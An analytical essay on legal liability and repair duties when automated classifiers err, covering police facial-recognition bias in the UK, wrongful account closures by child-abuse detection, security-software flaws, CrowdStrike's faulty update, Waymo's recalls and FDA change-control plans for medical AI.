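Police knowledge of the bias helps Choudhury least in his claim for false imprisonment. The police must justify the arrest by showing that the officer had reasonable grounds to suspect him and to believe that an arrest was necessary. Courts look mainly at what the arresting officer knew, so a warning to police chiefs in 2024 does not decide whether the arrest was lawful. It helps him more that police reissued guidance after the test, reminding officers shortly before his arrest that they needed more than a match. If the two men looked as different as he says, he could win this claim without proving any bias.

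Bias matters much more under the Equality Act. A practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the police can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Catching burglars is clearly a legitimate aim, but police chiefs had already used a setting that reduced the disadvantage, so they would have to justify abandoning it. The reversal is stronger evidence than the test alone because it proves they knew of a less discriminatory alternative and could adopt it quickly.

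Choudhury would still have to connect the bias to his own arrest. The error rates would help him more than equivalent figures would help a family in Allegheny County. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white ones. If those rates held in real use, and the burglar's own photograph was not in the database, about 99% of false matches for Asian suspects would not have occurred at the white rate. At a threshold of 0.75, the share would be 87%. Both are far above the "more likely than not" standard in a civil case. The force's best reply is that the software only suggested Choudhury, and officers then judged for themselves that he resembled the suspect.

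If he proves indirect discrimination, the court must consider other remedies before awarding damages, unless the police intended to discriminate. Evidence that police chiefs knew who would suffer from the lower threshold might help to show intention, though they may have accepted the disparity without wanting it.

If a force knew of the risk and did little about it, that could also strengthen the other two claims, because the force will find it hard to argue that its use of his photograph was fair or proportionate. Data protection law allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

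Thames Valley Police may not have chosen the threshold that produced the match. In March 2026 Jones explained that one chief constable sets it for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. So the force that made the arrest faces the claim, while another chief constable controlled the threshold and the Home Office controlled the software. British police have no equivalent of the qualified immunity that protected Michigan's officials, and a chief constable is normally liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty. Choudhury therefore has a defendant who can pay, but the claim puts little direct financial pressure on whoever could repair the system.

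### The developer and the replacement

No claim against Cognitec appears to have become public. Choudhury and the man arrested in South Wales both brought their claims against the police. The police are easier to hold liable because Cognitec did not set the threshold or arrest anyone, and because British product liability law covers death, injury and damage to property, but not distress or a night in custody.

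Cognitec can also argue that it had already improved its product. The police version dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that several later upgrades significantly reduced bias. Tests by the US standards agency NIST offer some support for this. For the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, the false match rate of Cognitec's algorithms fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one submitted in 2024. Upgrading might therefore have been a quicker fix than changing supplier, although police would have had to test the new version and probably reprocess all 19 million photographs.

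The Home Office instead chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national system to which the government has committed £26 million. The laboratory found settings at which the Idemia algorithm was accurate, with no significant differences between groups. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to use those settings. The question is reasonable because the old software also had a setting that greatly reduced the bias.

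The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026, but it is not yet in general use. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. The government plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using facial recognition. By 17 November the government had not put the bill before Parliament, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asked for more detail on the watchdog's powers and resources. When the test results came out in 2025, the commissioner had suggested that the government consider how to keep regulators informed of any known risk of bias.

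## Content moderation: accounts closed by child-abuse detection

Few people outside the big technology companies can test the systems that search for images of child sexual abuse, because possessing those images is a crime, with narrow exceptions. The National Physical Laboratory, by contrast, could lawfully hold the photographs it needed to measure the errors in the police's face-matching software. When a system wrongly flags a user's image as abuse, the company may close the user's account and report the user to the authorities as a suspected abuser.

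### Known images and new ones

Companies find many abuse images by fingerprint matching, which relies on a list of images people have already identified. Software turns each listed image into a code called a hash, does the same for every uploaded file, and flags any file whose code matches. PhotoDNA, a well-known version that Microsoft released in 2009, can recognise a picture even if someone has altered it slightly. Many of the hashes come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that also receives companies' reports of abuse and passes them to the police.

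An image classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has listed yet. Google developed one in 2018 and shared it with other companies, including Facebook. According to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Google trained it on potentially illegal images found in users' accounts, and on harmless images so that it would not flag babies in the bath. Unlike fingerprint matching, such a classifier can lead police to a child nobody knew was being abused.

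The two methods also make different mistakes. Fingerprint matching almost always identifies a listed image correctly, so a false positive usually means that the list is wrong, for instance because it includes a legal picture of a young-looking adult. The error recurs for everyone who stores that picture, but deleting that entry from the list fixes it. A classifier's false positive is typically a new picture, perhaps of the user's own child, that resembles an abuse image. It may be innocent only because a doctor asked for it, which the picture doesn't show, so retraining may not fix the error.

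NCMEC adds fingerprints of newly found abuse images to the list it shares with companies, so an image that a classifier wrongly flagged could also end up on that list. *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, cites testimony that NCMEC lists an image only if at least two of its analysts reach the same conclusion. That helps with careless mistakes, but neither analyst would have the doctor's request for the photograph.

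### The photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. His wife called their health care provider, and a nurse asked for pictures that the doctor could review before a video appointment. His wife sent some of Mark's. His phone had also backed up the photographs to Google. Two days later, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, and the phone number he needed to log in to other services.

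Google's classifier had flagged the pictures. A human reviewer would have looked at them before Google reported Mark to NCMEC. Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal within days without giving a reason. The San Francisco police obtained everything in his account and concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google the police report, and Google refused his appeal again.

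A father in Houston, Cassio, had almost the same experience that week. Police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician, but he did not get his account back either.

Google did not accept that it had made a mistake. Its head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs, and that a later search of his account found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was probably a family morning with his wife and son. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable. The second refusal is much harder to defend, because by then the police had examined far more evidence than Google's reviewers normally consider and had found no crime.

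In December 2022 Google began letting users give more context when they appealed, according to *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (Hill, 2022). *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) quotes the same reporting on a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She got her account back after four months, once the newspaper had raised her case. The fathers never recovered their accounts, though one retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police, according to *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* (Pixel Envy).

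Google now allows two appeals in these cases, and a reviewer re-evaluates the second. It also lists penalties milder than closing an account, such as a warning or the loss of certain services. It does not say how many appeals succeed. In 2021 it disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material, and in the first half of 2022 it disabled more than in all of 2021.

Mark asked a lawyer about suing and decided that it was "probably not worth $7,000".

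### The Instagram and Facebook bans

In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users began to complain that Meta, which owns both, had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher in London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and a human moderator apparently upheld the decision in June. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

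CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* reports that a Calgary musician had heard nothing roughly 130 days after appealing. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* reports that a restaurant owner recovered her account within days by following Meta's prompts, but a great-grandmother was still waiting after a Meta representative called her.

Meta has admitted fairly little. In June 2025 it acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025, but not which rules it affected. In July 2026 a spokesman said that Meta's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also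 said older tools had banned the five users whose cases The New York Times had raised. The 13% could be a real improvement, but without the number of staff mistakes, it does not show how many innocent people Meta still bans.

The cause of the wave of bans is not established. Meta did not tell users which post had broken the rules, so the many who blame AI for misreading family pictures are guessing. Hackers caused at least one false accusation, against the organiser of a Juneteenth group in New York, after seizing her accounts. Ryan's case suggests that human reviewers made mistakes too. Meta amended its child exploitation policy three times in the summer of 2025, but the first amendment came on 17 July, so the changes cannot explain his ban in May.

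The number of errors is also unknown. A petition against the bans had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but signing it doesn't show that a person's account was wrongly closed, and some of those who complain may have broken the rules. The restored accounts are better evidence of errors. Meta frequently reversed bans after the BBC asked about them, which suggests that its ordinary appeals were missing mistakes that a closer look could find.

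It is unclear how much of that closer review people now do. In March 2026, Meta said people would remain in charge of complex decisions, including reports to the police and appeals against account closures, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. Constantin describes the same plan as giving AI more power over appeals, and notes that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, some of whom had done this work. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (September 2026) describes a Toronto woman who could reach only chatbots after Meta closed her accounts.

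Meta's independent Oversight Board cannot hear most of these complaints, because users cannot appeal to it over a closed account. When the Board reviewed one closure at Meta's request, it received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who denied posting anything like child exploitation. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), urged platforms to give detailed reasons, let users explain their appeals in writing, and prioritise human review in borderline cases.

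Meta is also under pressure to ban more people. *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers a trial in which four states sought billions of dollars over harm to young users.

### Why these errors are hard to correct

Retraining a classifier requires examples of images it got wrong. American law lets a company keep, for limited purposes, material it has reported, and Google retains some, without the user's identity, to improve detection. A university or an independent auditor generally cannot keep such material. A smaller platform that uses someone else's classifier would struggle even to assemble a test set.

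Wrong labels may also make the error harder to fix. Google's reviewers had decided that the pictures broke its rules, and the detective told Mark he could do nothing about Mark's account, so Google's records may still class the pictures as abuse. If they do, retraining on them would teach the model to repeat the mistake, though Google has not said whether it used them. NCMEC's figures had a similar problem, because the more than 4,260 potential new child victims it reported to authorities in 2021 included the two fathers' sons.

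Successful appeals are too few and too unrepresentative to fill the gap. They come from people who persisted or found a reporter, while others may be too ashamed to tell anyone what the company accused them of. Police findings would be more useful if companies interpreted them carefully, since a closed investigation can mean that the picture was innocent or only that the evidence was weak.

Raising the threshold would spare some families a wrongful account closure, but it might leave a child with an abuser whom the classifier would otherwise have exposed. Few companies would want to defend that choice, and with good reason. But a company can keep the threshold and change what happens after a flag. It could report the picture, suspend the account, preserve its contents, and reconsider the suspension if the police find no crime. This would take some staff time and storage, and the classifier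 would detect just as much abuse. Under Learned Hand's test, a negligence claim for failing to do this would be much stronger than one for failing to retrain the classifier.

### The duty to report and the protection for reporting

American companies do not have to search for abuse images, but under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of an "apparent violation" of the child abuse laws must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars.

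Section 2258B protects providers from civil claims arising from these reports, with exceptions including intentional misconduct and actual malice. In defamation law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Pfefferkorn (2025) argues in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* that this protection, combined with possible fines for missed reports, encourages companies to report too much, since a false report has almost no consequences for them.

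William Lawshe stored legal adult pornography with Verizon, whose contractor Synchronoss compared customers' files with hash lists. In October 2022, one of his pictures matched an entry that NCMEC had tagged "apparent" abuse material. In January 2023, another matched an entry tagged "unconfirmed", which meant that the person's age was unclear. Synchronoss reported both pictures. Police arrested Lawshe because of the second report, and he later got the charges dropped. His lawsuit alleged that this report falsely stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole image and that the image showed a prepubescent child.

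In February 2025 the district court dismissed his claims over the first picture but let those over the second proceed. It reasoned that a match with an "unconfirmed" image did not by itself reveal an apparent violation, so Synchronoss had no duty to report it and the protection did not apply. The judge distinguished mistaken reports, which the law protects, from unfounded ones. The judge added that even if Synchronoss had to report the picture, falsely stating that it had viewed it could amount to actual malice.

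The ruling no longer stands. The parties settled in January 2026, and the court vacated its order on 2 February at their joint request. Other judges may still find the reasoning useful, but it binds nobody and carries little authority.

Pfefferkorn welcomed that outcome. She argues that courts cannot examine tens of millions of reports one by one, that reviewing abuse images traumatises staff, and that companies facing lawsuits might simply stop searching, which the law allows. These are strong objections to requiring human review of every match, but they matter less to Lawshe's allegation about the second report, because Synchronoss could have avoided that problem by truthfully saying that nobody had looked at the picture.

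### Good faith after a known error

A company's knowledge that its system sometimes makes mistakes does not normally amount to bad faith. Lawshe compared the companies to someone who knows that one package in ten contains a bomb and mails all ten. The court rejected the comparison because Lawshe had alleged only that "some" or "a substantial percentage" of matches were wrong. He gave no rate and identified only one other false report.

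Whether a match counts as an "apparent" violation could depend on the measured error rate. If a company knows that 2% of matches with a certain list are wrong, the next match still makes a violation likely, but if it knows that 70% are wrong, it can hardly call the next one an apparent violation without checking further. No binding decision makes this distinction, but it follows from the ordinary meaning of "apparent".

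Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 after checking AI training data. According to Pfefferkorn, a spokesperson later admitted that Amazon had over-reported to avoid missing anything, and that the reports included "a high percentage of false positives". This seems more like excessive caution than malice, and no user seems to have suffered. If Amazon kept the same settings after measuring the errors, its good faith would be easier to challenge.

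The original report about Mark would probably be protected. If a reviewer looked at the photographs and honestly misjudged them, the report was mistaken, even if Google knew that its reviewers sometimes made such mistakes. The police finding came later, so it cannot show that Google made the original report in bad faith, but it would matter if Google reported the same photographs again.

The Stored Communications Act, a separate federal statute, restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' files, but good-faith reliance on legal authority is a complete defence. The *Lawshe* court treated good faith as a question of what the company actually believed, which the court could not decide before seeing evidence. Internal error measurements would then be important evidence, which gives companies a reason not to make them.

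### Section 230 and contract terms

The reporting protection does not cover the decision to close an account. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually does, through two provisions. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that restricts material it considers objectionable, if it acts "in good faith". Section 230(c)(1) prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and has no good-faith condition. Courts have often applied (c)(1) to the removal of accounts and pages. In *Fyk v. Facebook* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that this protection does not depend on the company's motives. Proof that a company knew of a recurring error may therefore not help a banned user.

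A claim for breach of contract is somewhat more likely to succeed. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements, the Ninth Circuit allowed contract claims because the duty came from Meta's promises. But a banned user must find a specific promise that the company broke, and the terms of online services typically let companies suspend accounts and limit the damages users can recover. The user can therefore recover little for losing family photographs or for being falsely called an abuser in a private notice.

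Section 230 also blocks many claims by children whom a platform failed to protect. In *M.H. v. Omegle.com LLC* (2024), parents sued a video chat service on which a stranger had coerced their 11-year-old daughter into making abuse images. They lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, partly because they had not alleged that Omegle knowingly possessed the images. Goldman explains in *Omegle Defeats Lawsuit Over User's "Capping"* that a dissenting judge would have sent the case back to consider whether the company had been deliberately indifferent. Under that approach, the company's knowledge of a recurring danger would have mattered more.

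### European rights to reasons, appeals and error rates

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users procedural rights instead of relying mainly on lawsuits. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts content or closes an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

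Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after a decision to close an account. Platforms must reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay and may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith and pay its fees if the user wins. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act.

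These rights would help an Instagram user such as Ryan more than they would have helped Mark, because Articles 20 and 21 cover platforms that spread users' content to the public and generally not private photo storage, though a storage provider must still give reasons. Public platforms do not always comply well. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reported in October that Meta was still closing accounts without a clear explanation, often those of queer and progressive users.

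Article 15 of the Act also requires platforms to publish regular reports on the number of complaints, how often they reversed their decisions, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

A published error rate can look reassuring when it is a percentage of all posts rather than of removals. In its 2026 report, Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that limit would be 200 million wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company removed less than 1% of all items. If both figures were close to their limits, about one removal in ten was wrong. Neither figure counts closed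 accounts or shows how often an accusation of child exploitation was false.

Reversal rates can also mislead. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of the users appeal, and it restores 30 accounts. It has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but only 3% of all closures. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because some innocent users never appealed and the platform may have wrongly rejected others. Independent reviewers could produce a better estimate by re-examining a random sample of closures, with access to the users' explanations. If the platform published that estimate separately for child exploitation, someone like Lawshe would have the error rate that his complaint lacked.

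## Repair and disclosure rules for security software, cars and medical software

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation errors but sets no deadline for fixing one that keeps recurring. The rules for security software, cars and medical devices set deadlines for reporting faults discovered after sale, and some apply even while nobody knows how to fix the fault. These rules rarely determine who pays for the harm, though a missed deadline or an ignored report is good evidence of carelessness.

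### How researchers disclose a security flaw

If a researcher publishes a flaw in a security product immediately, attackers can use it before the vendor has a fix, but if she tells only the vendor, the vendor may put off the repair for years. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the vendor, with or without a patch.

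These deadlines are customs with no legal force. A vendor that misses one gets bad publicity, and attackers who read the announcement of the flaw can target its customers.

Many published flaws receive a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that US government rules that require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities usually mean those in a national database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools work in much the same way, so a flaw without a number is easy to overlook. A numbered flaw also has a public date, after which neither the vendor nor a business customer can easily claim not to have known about it.

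### Cylance and Proofpoint

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published research showing that attackers could disguise malicious programs so that the product classified them as harmless. Cylance learned of the weakness the same day, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* called it "completely irresponsible" to publish without going to the company first. The disguise reportedly worked for about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests.

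Cylance had a patch ready by 21 July and installed it automatically. The company had removed the features easiest to manipulate, strengthened the model and added checks for tampering. It declared the weakness "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It wrote, "We do not expect an easy solution," and advised customers to add other layers of protection.

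The CERT/CC notice lists no CVE number for this weakness. If a customer had suffered a similar attack a month later and sued Cylance for failure to warn, the company's statement would probably have hurt its defense, because CERT/CC had publicly explained why the problem was likely to return.

Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number, CVE-2019-20634, in March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes how the filter revealed information about its scoring that could help senders of malicious email get better scores. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the product had the weakness but rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It argued that the affected component detected only spam, not malware, and that the vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine that the technique could not copy.

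Proofpoint recommended changes to customers' settings rather than releasing a patch, and classed this remedy as temporary in its own severity rating. The advice was reasonable because the changes were easy to make. It also shifted some responsibility to customers, since a company that ignored the advice and then let in harmful mail would have trouble blaming Proofpoint for all of the damage.

### When the whole method has the weakness

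In March 2020 CERT/CC published a general notice about classifiers that are neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence such a model's inputs can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended training models on manipulated examples, which makes attacks much harder but not impossible, and adding other defences around the model. It notified no vendors because the notice was not about any particular product.

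Spring and colleagues, some of whom wrote that notice, considered what would happen if the weakness had a CVE number. The CVE system assumes that a vendor will make the repair, but no vendor owns gradient descent. The numbering rules give a single number to a method that nobody can use securely, so every product containing such a network would share one entry, which would stay open until researchers solved the underlying problem. Many organisations require their staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, but in this case they would have no fix to install. They might not know which of their products had the weakness, since vendors seldom disclose their algorithms.

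The severity score would also do little to help the owner of a spam filter judge how worried to be. It reflects a reasonable worst case, and because cars as well as spam filters use neural networks, the authors gave the weakness the maximum score of 10. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list the weakness as a category, a type of mistake that many products share, instead of giving it a CVE number.

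The paper also considers numbering each trained model separately. This would allow more specific advice, but every released model would have an open entry because, according to the paper, no known model could withstand an attacker who understood its defences. Like Cylance's patch, a patch for one model stops the known attack but leaves the general weakness in place.

The 2020 notice makes it hard for a company that sells a security product based on machine learning to argue that it could not have foreseen manipulation. But the company is not negligent for failing to fix an error that nobody can fix. Under Learned Hand's test, a claim would therefore depend on whether the company failed to take less burdensome precautions, such as testing the model against known attacks, adding other defences and warning customers.

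Spring and colleagues suggest one way to tell a specific flaw from the general weakness. A product's security policy could be an acceptable rate of false negatives or false positives, and an attacker's ability to push the rate above that level would count as a vulnerability. If a vendor accepts a miss rate of 1% and learns that simple disguises raise it to 50%, the product has a specific flaw to repair, even though no model is perfect.

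None of this helps people affected by an ordinary false positive. If an email filter keeps blocking a small firm's invoices and no attacker is involved, the firm has no CVE number or customary deadline to cite.

### The European duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made part of this custom a legal duty for hardware and software on the EU market, including products sold before that date. When a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and anything they can do to protect themselves.

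A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or an interim measure becomes available, so the reporting duty does not require a manufacturer to find a repair. The Act's wider duty to deal with vulnerabilities without delay applies from December 2027, and separate product liability rules cover liability for missing updates. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting duty is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the article on fines also applies only from December 2027.

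The duty only partly fits learned classifiers. Every antivirus product misses some malware each day, and the Act does not define when a recurring miss becomes a vulnerability. The duty does not apply to a bank that builds a fraud filter for its own use, because the bank has not put a product on the market.

Limiting the duty to exploited flaws keeps the number of reports manageable. Spring and colleagues put the number of new CVE entries in 2019 at about 20,000. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000.

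Repairs have not kept up with reports of flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that, in a public ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the share may rise. A 90-day deadline is reasonable only if maintainers can deal with each report as it arrives, and a small volunteer project that receives fifty at once cannot. Missing the deadline is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness for such a project than for a large company with one report to handle.

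### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Pressure to act quickly can also lead a company to skip tests. CrowdStrike's Falcon software checks customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection content to help Falcon recognise recently observed attack techniques. The content referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows.

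CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed.

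Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower version of its fraud claim. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

CrowdStrike says its contract with Delta limits its liability to single-digit millions of dollars, but Georgia courts generally do not enforce such limits against a grossly negligent party. Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. If that is right, the burden of testing was tiny compared with the expected harm. CrowdStrike's best argument may be that it should not owe Delta's whole loss. Other airlines recovered sooner, and CrowdStrike blames Delta's own systems and decisions for the extra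 days. A court could divide the loss, as Hand's court did for the sinking of the barge *Anna C*.

The CrowdStrike failure is a good reason to set short deadlines for warnings and interim measures, and to leave more time for testing a repair. A poorly tested repair can crash computers, a risk that a hasty warning doesn't carry even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### Reporting a car defect before there is a remedy

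American car law already separates the warning from the repair. *49 C.F.R. PART 573* requires a manufacturer to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days in 1971 (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*), but the limit is still five.

The manufacturer must then write to owners within 60 days of its report, even if it has no remedy yet. If it has none, it sends a second letter once a remedy exists. The repair is normally free. Until a car is repaired, its owner can decide whether to keep driving it, but dealers may not hand over new cars that have the defect. Companies with 35 or more rental cars must stop renting out the recalled ones. They can resume before the final repair only if they have made a temporary alteration that the manufacturer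 has specified and that removes the risk.

The main weakness is that the five days run from the manufacturer's own determination, so a company can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. Courts have limited this tactic by holding that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have made the determination. The maximum civil penalty is now about $139 million for a related series of violations. General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum, for reporting its faulty ignition switches late. Some of its staff had known of the problem for about a decade, and the company later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

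### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxi software has to recognise hazards, although it is not a protective classifier, and the company has struggled to repair a recurring error in it. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a safety committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

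Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, 49 days after the first review, and reported it to NHTSA on 12 June, within the five-working-day limit. It did not yet have a remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded the freeway restriction as the interim measure and required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

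The problem came back, and Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide the following week.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed that repair on 6 November. The other was for closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for that problem, and at the end of November it was still keeping the cars off freeways to avoid it.

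Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and the June software may have helped. Its cars had 13 such incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, but these counts are weak evidence without the distance the cars drove on freeways. The restriction is sensible for now, because it stops the known error while the cars keep driving on other roads, where Waymo says they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Deciding when to lift it is harder. Waymo has already lifted it twice this year and seen new incidents, so it would struggle to defend a third attempt without strong evidence that the new software works on real roads.

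NHTSA is also checking whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update.

The recall rules also make it harder for an interim measure to become permanent. After Waymo cars drove into standing water on roads with higher speed limits, the company updated its maps and tightened its weather limits by 20 April 2026. NHTSA treated these changes as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

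Letters to owners informed no one outside the company in these cases, because Waymo owns every car. The people most at risk were construction workers, police officers and other drivers, who could learn of the defect only from the news or NHTSA's public files. Most protective classifiers have the same problem, since the deployer often runs the system itself and the people it harms are not its customers. Still, the June filing gives the dates of the incidents, the reviews, the decision and the repair. A similar filing by Allegheny County would have revealed when the county discovered that its child-welfare tool was showing wrong scores, and how long the repair took.

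### Approving medical retraining in advance

The need for regulatory approval can delay repairs to medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily count as such a change, and authorisation often takes months. To address this, Congress in December 2022 let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

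Under FDA guidance finalised for AI-based devices in December 2024, a plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also states the performance the new version must reach and how users will learn of the change. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and covers how several changes might affect one another. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a tool that finds brain bleeds into one that finds tumours.

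Suppose such a tool misses too many bleeds on images from a new type of scanner. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version detects at least 92% of bleeds on every type of scanner in a test set that the developers have never used for training. Retraining raises detection on the new scanner from 80% to 93%, but lowers it on an older one from 94% to 90%. The manufacturer may not release this version, even if it does better overall, because its detection rate on the older scanner is now below 92%.

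A plan works only for errors that somebody foresaw. If the tool also turned out to miss bleeds in patients with a rare skull shape, and the plan did not cover this, the manufacturer would probably need a new authorisation. A plan also permits retraining but does not require it, and sets no deadline for repairing a known error.

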